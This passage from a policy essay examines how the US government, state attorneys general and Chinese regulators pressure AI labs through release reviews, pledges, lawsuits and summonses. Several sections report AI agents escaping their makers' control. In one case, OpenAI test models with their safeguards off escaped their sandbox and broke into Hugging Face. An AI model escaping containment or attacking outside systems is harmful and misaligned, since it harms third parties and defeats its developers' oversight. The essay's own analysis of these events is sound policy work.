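Over the next two weeks the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company announced that it would put all three versions on general release on July 9. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

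### A licence without the paperwork

The official's reply was accurate about the law, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on June 26 without breaking any known rule. But the process had most of the practical effect of a licence and few of the protections that usually come with one.

| | A typical licensing law | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One named agency | Two White House offices asked for the limits, CAISI tested the model, and two cabinet secretaries held talks with OpenAI |
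| What the applicant must show | Published criteria | No published criteria |
| How long it takes | Often a fixed deadline | Altman hoped for a "couple of weeks" |
| The result | A written decision | A reported "green light" that the White House denied giving |
| Acting without approval | A penalty set by law | No stated penalty, two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic |
| Disputing the result | An appeal | No decision to appeal against |

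Denying that it decided anything lets the White House deflect blame. It can say that it never approved the release if attackers later misuse the model, or that OpenAI chose to wait if the delay proves pointless. A licensing agency would have to defend its decision either way.

But the informal process was quick. The limits lasted 13 days, and officials didn't have to shut down a model already in use, as they had with Fable 5. A statutory agency with a 60-day deadline might well have taken the full 60 days. OpenAI also had more warning than Anthropic, and Altman seemed satisfied. In interviews he called the talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). He also praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6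 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. They may have fixed real weaknesses, or they may have been minor, since OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for ways around its safeguards before the preview began. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether two weeks of restricted access made the model safer. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, also released updated models in the week of July 9. Officials had published no threshold for review, so outsiders could not tell whether they had quietly reviewed these models, considered them too weak to matter or overlooked them.

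Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" about the White House's process, both for the country and for the developers. Altman told CNBC that everyone was going through it for the first time and would learn to do it better. Inexperience is a fair defence of one improvised review, but it would be a weak one if the White House were still improvising by the tenth.

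### Who gets a model first

A week after the wide release, officials were reportedly still deciding who could use other restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The government's own programme for this was called Gold Eagle, and the White House again described participation as voluntary. CNBC relied on two anonymous people familiar with the matter, but their account matches Altman's memo and the list of approved users that Lutnick attached to his June letter about Mythos 5.

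Officials who approve the early users of a model are handing out a commercial advantage, and companies will lobby for it. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find the flaws in its own software first, and a security company can sell that service to others.

There is a good argument for letting officials veto particular users. A lab can check who owns a company, but the NSA may know that foreign spies are inside that company's network and be unable to tell the lab. The suspicions about a South Korean member of Glasswing are an example. This argument supports letting officials object to certain companies more than it supports having them approve every customer, because most of the 20 or so companies in a first group are likely to be well known. Officials could object within a few days and otherwise leave the choice to the lab. The June 2 order describes the choice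 of partners as joint.

In September the White House reportedly went further and asked labs to withhold new models from British testers. Britain's AI Security Institute is CAISI's counterpart and has an agreement with it to share research and testing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Officials could argue that each extra tester increases the risk of a leak, and that a model's weaknesses are sensitive until they are fixed. The Commerce Department's June reading of export law would also have treated access by a British official as a kind of export. But Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. Excluding it removes a second examination that might catch what the first one missed. The order's section on frontier models does not address foreign testers, so a lab that received this request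 could not tell from the text whether it was part of the voluntary framework or a separate demand.

### Influence in both directions

The labs also influenced the government. The May draft of the order would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, and the signed version gives them 30. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump also reportedly spoke to several technology executives, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, on the day he called off the May signing. A shorter review is not necessarily worse for the public, since three months is a long time to keep a useful product from everyone. But the people who would bear the risk of too short a review had no comparable access to the president.

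More seriously, five labs reportedly helped set the thresholds that determine which models the government reviews. The order gives developers a part in designing the voluntary framework, but it leaves the threshold to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials. In that process, it mentions developers only as parties with whom the government may share its assessments. Supplying test results and commenting on the method would have been ordinary and probably necessary, since the labs know their models best, but helping to choose the threshold would have gone beyond the role the order gives them.

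The finished August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check which of these happened. They would need to know where the threshold lies relative to the models of the five labs and of companies that were not consulted. A threshold just above the five labs' current models would spare them a review. A low one would catch smaller competitors, who would find it harder to keep engineers in Washington for two weeks, as OpenAI did. The labs could benefit from either, and so far the known restrictions have fallen on the two leading companies. That makes simple regulatory capture less likely, but the system could still suit the leaders better once they have learned how to get through it.

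The government's influence on the labs is easier to document. It obtained early access to the two labs' models, a say over their customers and, from Anthropic, a promise of staff and computing power for government research. It asked for these things while it had the power to take a lab's products off the market, which gave the labs good reason to be careful in public. Altman may have moved from criticism in June to praise in July because the process had gone better than he feared, or because his company would soon need to bring its next model to the same officials. Axios concluded that AI companies "need to keep the government happy".

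The public sees few of the terms that officials and the labs now agree on. Officials may be lenient with the labs because they depend on them for technical knowledge, and the labs may agree to things that have little to do with safety in order to get a quick release.

### The testing centre

CAISI was the part of the government best suited to giving such reviews a neutral technical basis, but in April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His replacement resigned within months. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models while they implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's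 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

A short pause in publishing could have been sensible, because a report on a model's hacking skills might have revealed something about the classified tests. But the framework was due on August 1, and the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing in November.

CAISI is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, less than the $15 million that Axios reported and about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The American figures may count different things, but both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs $84 million,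 which is about what Britain already spends on its institute, so the estimate looks more realistic.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to manage the centre with him about six months earlier. Their offices had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

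A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The GPT-5.6 episode, in which OpenAI dealt with at least four parts of the government, supports this explanation. Some people also think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that political staff could alter or withhold its findings to please the industry.

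The centre was never as independent as the Federal Reserve, because it belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss. But the new arrangement also removes the separation between the people who test a model and the people who negotiate with its maker. An official who has told a lab to wait wants a test result that justifies the delay, while one who has promised the industry little interference wants a reassuring result. If the reports were public, outside researchers could catch a distorted result. With secret reports and a short chain of command, the centre's staff would have to resist the pressure themselves.

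### The Joint Commitment of September 29

During September, alarm grew about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control and hacked other systems. On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, and they all signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

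The four-point plan relies on supervision inside each company. It calls for

- "robust internal controls" over the company's AI;
- internal auditing of its work;
- an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls are working;
- a committee of the board of directors to evaluate what both sets of auditors report.

The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*), and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding". He said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and that he would name someone to oversee it. In October he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his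 "AI czar", to coordinate federal work to keep the US lead in the technology. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

The plan closely resembles the system US law imposes on public companies' accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required an independent audit committee on the board and an outside check of a large company's internal controls. It also created a body to inspect the auditors and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false reports. The accord includes the committees and auditors but not the inspectors or penalties. Accountants can also refer to detailed standards their profession developed over decades, while auditors of AI controls have much less guidance. A company that picks and pays its own auditor may therefore choose one that interprets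 "robust" leniently.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the dangers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put so much faith in companies policing themselves. His colleague Shri Narayanan viewed the accord more favourably and thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

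The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but on the day it was signed, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government reviews of new models mandatory. The companies' promise to police themselves gave any senator who disliked the bill an easy reason to wait, though the timing doesn't prove that the White House arranged the accord to stop the bill. Trump also said that day that he would "never stifle" the technology, so the companies had little cause to fear that he would soon make their promises mandatory.

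### The 2023 pledges

The government had tried public pledges before. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights, and telling the public about their systems' limits. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The 2026 accord is similarly unclear about who would provide that oversight.

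*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures about each of the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

The scores measure disclosure, which is only part of compliance. A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, and a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. So the 17% is good evidence that the pledge gave the public no way to find out whether the companies were careless, but only weak evidence that they were. The high scores don't show how much the pledges achieved either, because a lab might have tested its models and published the results anyway.

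The 2023 pledges had some pressure behind them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) described them as a step towards a legal regime and said the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Three months after the first group signed, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, including tests of whether users could get around the safeguards. A company in 2023 could therefore expect that breaking its promises would speed up binding rules. President Trump scrapped the reporting requirement in 2025, which removed most of that pressure.

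### What a threat adds to a pledge

OpenAI complied with the GPT-5.6 request almost completely within days, whereas the 2023 pledges produced uneven results over two years. This is partly because the request was much more specific. "Give this model to these 20 companies first" leaves far less room for interpretation than "protect your model weights." But OpenAI disliked the request and followed it anyway, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's products off the market, so the threat of similar action was probably a major reason it complied.

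Labs have also held back models without any known threat from the government. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April before any official had asked it to, and OpenAI stopped its September release on its own initiative. Both companies had selfish as well as public-spirited reasons, because a model that helped someone attack a hospital would bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation. These examples suggest that pledges are most reliable when a lab already sees the danger, and least reliable when it thinks the danger is exaggerated, as Anthropic did when officials complained about Fable 5, or when a precaution would let a competitor get ahead. A joint pledge can help a little with the competition problem even without a penalty, since each lab knows the others have promised to take the same precaution.

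Officials find threats useful because a threat can move a lab that disagrees with them. But a threat is only as good as the officials' judgement, and labs learn to satisfy the officials instead of making their models safer. Like the drug companies with their list prices, a lab under review can make visible concessions, by delaying a launch and handing over a list of customers.

Public disclosure matters as much as pressure. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 pledges because anyone could read them. Nobody outside the government and a few companies can do the same for the August framework, even if the labs follow it fully. The Joint Commitment is at least public, so in a year researchers will be able to ask which companies have appointed an external auditor and what the auditor found.

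A public promise can also be legally enforceable even if it has no penalty clause. State attorneys general could sue a lab under consumer-protection law if it advertised an external audit and never arranged one, and they would not need the White House's agreement.

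## State attorneys general and AI companies

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and voters elect 43 of the 50. Attorneys general do not answer to the president, so a lab that has satisfied the White House can still face a lawsuit from any of them. By mid-November 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, mostly under laws passed long before ChatGPT was released.

### Powers that need no AI statute

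Every state bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, a state compares what a company told the public with what was true, so it doesn't need a law saying how safe a chatbot must be.

Fines usually depend on the number of violations. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), and California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Judges have considerable freedom to decide what counts as one violation. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted once, each defendant would owe about $200,000. If a judge instead counted a million misled users, each would owe $2.5 billion. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury fined Meta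 $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and that a judge later added $567 million.

Attorneys general can also demand a company's documents before they sue. A coalition of 42 of them opened an investigation of OpenAI in June 2026, days after the company filed confidentially to go public (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Their subpoena covered advertising, health data, children and the elderly, and the model's tendency to flatter its users, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Such a demand is expensive to answer and may turn up embarrassing emails. If the company resists, though, the state has to ask a judge to enforce the demand, which is slow. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,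 and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively.

The power of state attorneys general over charities matters for only a few AI companies, including OpenAI. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits registered elsewhere. In Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, who OpenAI says are "all of humanity".

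### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it planned to remove the subsidiary from the nonprofit's oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to check that the nonprofit was being treated fairly.

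In 2025 OpenAI dropped that plan and proposed that the nonprofit keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Campaigners and Elon Musk also opposed the original plan, but the attorneys general were the officials whose objection could have delayed it. In late October 2025 both agreed not to object to the new version.

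The California Department of Justice (2025) published its signed memorandum with OpenAI. Its main terms largely match the ones Delaware announced:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Control | Only the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| Major changes | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell itself |
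| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
| The committee's chair | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend all the company's board meetings |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, do not sit on the company's board |
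| Oversight by California | OpenAI gives 21 days' notice of major changes, and its senior staff are available to meet officials every quarter |

These are far more specific than anything the White House got from the labs in public in 2026. But the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. The committee can stop a dangerous release but is not required to. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

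The memorandum's first term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, which has nothing to do with safety and little to do with charity. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists this among the concessions Bonta won. As an elected official who could veto a large employer's plans, he had an obvious reason to ask for jobs as well.

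### Enforcing the terms

The memorandum sends disputes to a San Francisco court and sets no fines. Neither side can end it alone. If OpenAI broke a term, Bonta could ask the judge to order it to comply. He could also argue that his consent was no longer valid, because he gave it on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate. But a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had paid for their shares. Delaware's announcement does not name a court or a penalty, though Jennings keeps her ordinary powers over charities.

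Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so an outsider who thinks OpenAI has broken it can do little except complain to Bonta. The campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI complained to him about OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras (Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, the contract is worth $20 billion, and OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another board member all own shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't forbid such deals.

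Neither attorney general appears to have asked a court to enforce the terms. Only one term had a deadline, and OpenAI met it about six weeks early, when the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. That gave the nonprofit two directors, out of eleven, who don't also sit on the company's board. The other nine sit on both boards and are supposed to supervise themselves. The *Report Card* says the memorandum requires OpenAI to give the safety committee enough staff, but the memorandum contains no such term. This is a serious omission, because part-time directors can't use a veto well unless someone tells them what is going wrong.

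In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The committee could not have halted the break-in because OpenAI itself had not noticed it.

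On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI and the nonprofit that is supposed to keep the company safe. Instead of charity law, he used unfair competition and public nuisance law, which makes sense because they let him seek fines and a court order to remove the danger. He also had a promising deception claim because OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the state's frontier AI statute had not required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A broad old law therefore applied to conduct that the legislature had failed to anticipate a year earlier.

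### Why this bargain ended in writing

OpenAI needed an assurance from Jennings and Bonta that it could show to investors, who would hesitate to buy into a structure that a state might later ask a court to undo. The officials needed a document too, because they would lose most of their leverage once the deal closed and could then rely only on what OpenAI had signed. This was unusual, because a company under threat mostly wants the official to go away, and neither side gains much from a written record.

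Attorneys general Jennings and Bonta also had clear legal authority, so they had no reason to avoid a court. They drew their demands from charity law, asking that the nonprofit keep its mission, its control and a fair share of the assets. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, by contrast, had doubtful authority over Anthropic's models and did not say in his June letter what would satisfy him.

The attorneys general also had time. Jennings took more than a year, which would have been too slow to be useful against a model that was already helping hackers. The method also depends on the company having a charitable parent and needing permission. Google and Meta have no such parent, and OpenAI may never need the same permission again.

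### Missouri's letters about President Trump

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft about how their chatbots had responded when asked to put the five most recent presidents in order by their records on antisemitism. His office complained that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last, although he had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords. Bailey argued that because the companies presented their chatbots as sources of neutral fact, a biased ranking might deceive consumers.

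He demanded all documents about "down-ranking" or "suppressing" any input to shape the answers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that this could cover almost everything a company has written about training a model.

Bailey is right that a state can punish a company for lying about its product if it advertises a neutral chatbot and secretly trains it to favour one party. But an unflattering ranking is poor evidence of such a lie, because which president was best or worst on antisemitism is a matter of opinion, and the user had asked for an opinion. Genevieve Lakier, whose history of jawboning covers many similar episodes, told Platformer that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. She relied on *Vullo*, the NRA's case against New York's financial supervisor.

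The objection assumes that a chatbot's answers count as speech, which US courts have not settled. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that if they do not, officials could dictate what chatbots say. FIRE made the same argument to a court hearing a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. OpenAI will probably use the First Amendment to defend itself against states that accuse ChatGPT of coaching teenagers in self-harm. A broad ruling against OpenAI would help those states, but it would also help officials who dislike a chatbot's politics. A state can partly avoid this problem by suing over what the company said about its product's safety instead of what the chatbot said.

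Missouri did not sue, according to FIRE. Bailey left office later that year, and neither he nor his successor, Catherine Hanaway, seems to have announced any findings. FIRE thinks the letter "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to change its answers, but offers no evidence that it did. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not comment when Platformer asked, perhaps out of fear or perhaps only out of legal caution.

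Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that officials who write such letters often don't need to win in court. They may find embarrassing documents, and companies often prefer to appease the officials. Bailey did not write to Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler", an omission that is hard to justify in an inquiry into chatbots and antisemitism.

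### The letters about children

State attorneys general have used joint letters, which were not legal orders, to press AI companies about harm to children. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned the companies that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". In December, 42 of them sent the main companies a list of safeguards, including outside audits and procedures for reporting harmful answers. According to the law firm Skadden, they objected to companies using children as "guinea pigs".

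Companies did change their products, but families, legislators and prosecutors were acting at about the same time:

| Date | Pressure | What companies changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | 44 attorneys general send their warning | |
| August 26, 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | California and Delaware write to OpenAI about children | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
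| October 2025 | California passes a chatbot law | |
| November 2025 | | Character.AI, already facing lawsuits, ends open-ended chats for under-18s |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general list safeguards | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI, and 42 attorneys general investigate it | |
| August 2026 | Meta settles states' child-safety claims for up to $18 billion | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

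OpenAI promised parental controls a day after the first letter and could hardly have planned them in that time. The parents' lawsuit explains the timing better, since the company made the promise on the day they sued, though it had probably been working on the idea already. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its ban, so officials can claim some credit. But the company was also fighting families in court, and a judgment could have cost it far more than its teenage users were worth.

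ChatGPT for Teens came eight months after the December letter but only two months after the subpoena and Florida's lawsuit. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, said in October that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

New laws probably explain less about the dates, but they also apply to small companies that no attorney general has ever written to. Skadden counted at least six states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of 2025, some with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. A Texas law taking effect in January 2026 allowed fines of up to $200,000.

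Of the letters, the one from Bonta and Jennings most plausibly achieved something on its own. On September 5, 2025, while they were still deciding whether to object to OpenAI's restructuring, they told the company they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children, according to the Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). Seven weeks later, OpenAI promised in the California memorandum to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens". Almost any measure could satisfy that vague promise, but a court can at least enforce it.

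A letter can also help a later lawsuit, because a company that has received a detailed warning from 42 states will find it hard to claim that it did not know of the danger. The states moved from letter to investigation more quickly after the Hugging Face attack. A coalition demanded explanations from OpenAI in August 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama, one of its members, had issued a subpoena by August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

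### What the lawsuits ask for

On October 14, 2026, eight states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers and adults. The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Texas sued nine days later and asked for an order requiring OpenAI to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for every new model (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). A county judge who granted that request would in effect create the licensing system that Trump's June order disclaimed, but only for OpenAI.

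In a consumer-protection trial, a judge would have to hear OpenAI's side and give reasons, and OpenAI could appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. But such a trial is a poor place to decide how anyone should build advanced AI, because the judge hears about only one defendant, mostly from people it has harmed.

Attorneys general also choose their targets. Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action against Musk, although his company's chatbot, Grok, had let users make fake pornographic images of real people, including children, and California was investigating. Paxton's press release also repeats, almost word for word, a passage about OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" from the complaint that the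 Florida Attorney General's Office had filed in June. That makes it less likely that the case grew out of harms Texas had found itself.

Still, the states had good reasons to pick OpenAI. They say ChatGPT has nearly half of the US market, and OpenAI had admitted that its models attacked another company. Bonta, a Democrat with no such tie to Musk, sued it too. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be singling the company out over a problem every major lab had found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month earlier, he had responded to the eight states by calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

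## Summonses and vague rules in China

Chinese companies can sue regulators in theory but seldom do, according to Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022). Chinese technology companies also rarely criticise regulators in the press, whereas OpenAI can criticise the attorneys general while fighting them in court. When China's antitrust authority fined the online retailer Alibaba almost $2.8 billion in April 2021, Alibaba thanked it. Officials can therefore change what a company does through a meeting or a message, and the public may never learn what they asked for.

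### Summonses and private instructions

In a regulatory summons, officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and demand a correction or an explanation. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat the summons itself as a penalty, which leaves the company with little to appeal against. Officials often announce a summons publicly, which also warns the rest of the industry.

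The demands can go well beyond the original complaint. In April 2021 regulators summoned 34 internet companies together and gave them a month to stop shutting out competitors. All publicly promised to do so, and the online retailer JD.com also promised to comply better with laws on advertising, prices and consumer protection.

Other instructions stay private. In a review of Zhang's book *High Wire*, Yan (2025) recalls research in China more than a decade earlier, when staff at internet companies followed censorship instructions that propaganda officials sent to their phones every day. Yan thinks little has changed, but these recollections predate today's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

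A company that ignores private advice may face formal action. The CAC reportedly urged the ride-hailing company Didi to review its data security before selling shares in New York. Didi went ahead with the sale in June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced an investigation, and it then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

Vague laws make such advice harder to refuse, because a company can't be sure it has obeyed them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect that August. They cover services offered to the Chinese public but not research that stays inside a company. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that damages the country's image. They must also take "effective measures" to make their services more transparent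 and their output more accurate. The measures don't define damage to the country's image or set a limit on errors.

Some of this vagueness helped companies. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final text requires "effective measures" instead, a vaguer duty but one that a company can fulfil. The law firm Han Kun (2023) considered the final text more tolerant of immature services.

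A provider must also register if its service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", a phrase that could describe almost any public chatbot. The provider tests its training data and its model's answers and submits the results to the local internet regulator, which can also test the model with its own questions. The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee made the test more specific. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. Because of the second limit, a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

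Companies still had to guess. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, so the company asked competitors what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, after months. But the CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the process didn't keep most serious developers out.

### Zhang's explanation of the swings

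Zhang, a law professor now at the University of Southern California, studied the technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 in *High Wire* (2024). Zhang compares Chinese regulation to acrobats forming a human pyramid on a tightrope. The top leaders stand above the regulators, who stand above the companies, with consumers, workers and small merchants at the bottom. Zhang calls the system hierarchical, volatile and fragile.

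China's leaders have great power but little time or expertise, so they rely on regulators for information. Regulators depend on their superiors for promotion, so while the leaders want growth, regulators who report trouble or punish a successful company risk their careers. As a result, problems build up. Companies use the delay to lobby and to expand into gaps in the law. Censorship makes it hard for the public to complain until the harm is severe.

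Eventually a crisis reaches the leaders, and they demand action. Regulators now advance their careers by being strict, and they compete with one another for new powers. Courts rarely restrain them, so they tend to go too far. Once the economic damage worries the leaders, they ease off, and the cycle can begin again. According to Yan's review, the crackdown lasted about 18 months.

Zhang's account explains why the same officials can be both too slow and too harsh. It is less useful for prediction, because we can't tell from it how bad a problem must become before the leaders act. US policy on cryptocurrency also swung sharply, in that case after an election, so such swings can have causes other than an authoritarian hierarchy.

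### Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, arranged small loans through its payment app. Banks supplied almost 98% of the money, so they would bear most of the losses if borrowers didn't repay. China's central bank had been drafting stricter rules since 2018. Meanwhile, the securities regulator was speeding up Ant's share offering, which would have boosted a new stock market for technology companies in Shanghai.

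On October 24, 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, accused state banks in a speech of having a "pawn shop" mentality. On November 2, four financial regulators summoned him and other Ant executives. The same day they released draft rules that would require online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for joint loans. On November 3 the Shanghai exchange halted Ant's share sale because of changes in the regulatory environment, although the new lending rules were still a draft. The sale would have been the largest in history.

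Many Western reports treated the decision as revenge for the speech. Zhang argues that Ant's conflict with financial regulators was much older, and that the speech led the regulators to tell the leaders how serious the conflict was. The central bank's earlier drafts support her. But officials could have required Ant to share the lending risk before they approved the sale, and the timing is hard to explain without the speech.

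The Alibaba fine fits Zhang's account better. JD.com complained in 2015 that Alibaba was forcing merchants to choose between the two platforms. The antitrust authority did not announce an investigation until December 24, 2020, after the leaders had called for tougher enforcement. It finished in under four months, fined Alibaba, and sent it 16 requests on subjects such as data protection and customer disputes. The requests were not legally binding, but officials supervised Alibaba's "rectification" for three years, until August 2024, according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*.

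### What the crackdown cost

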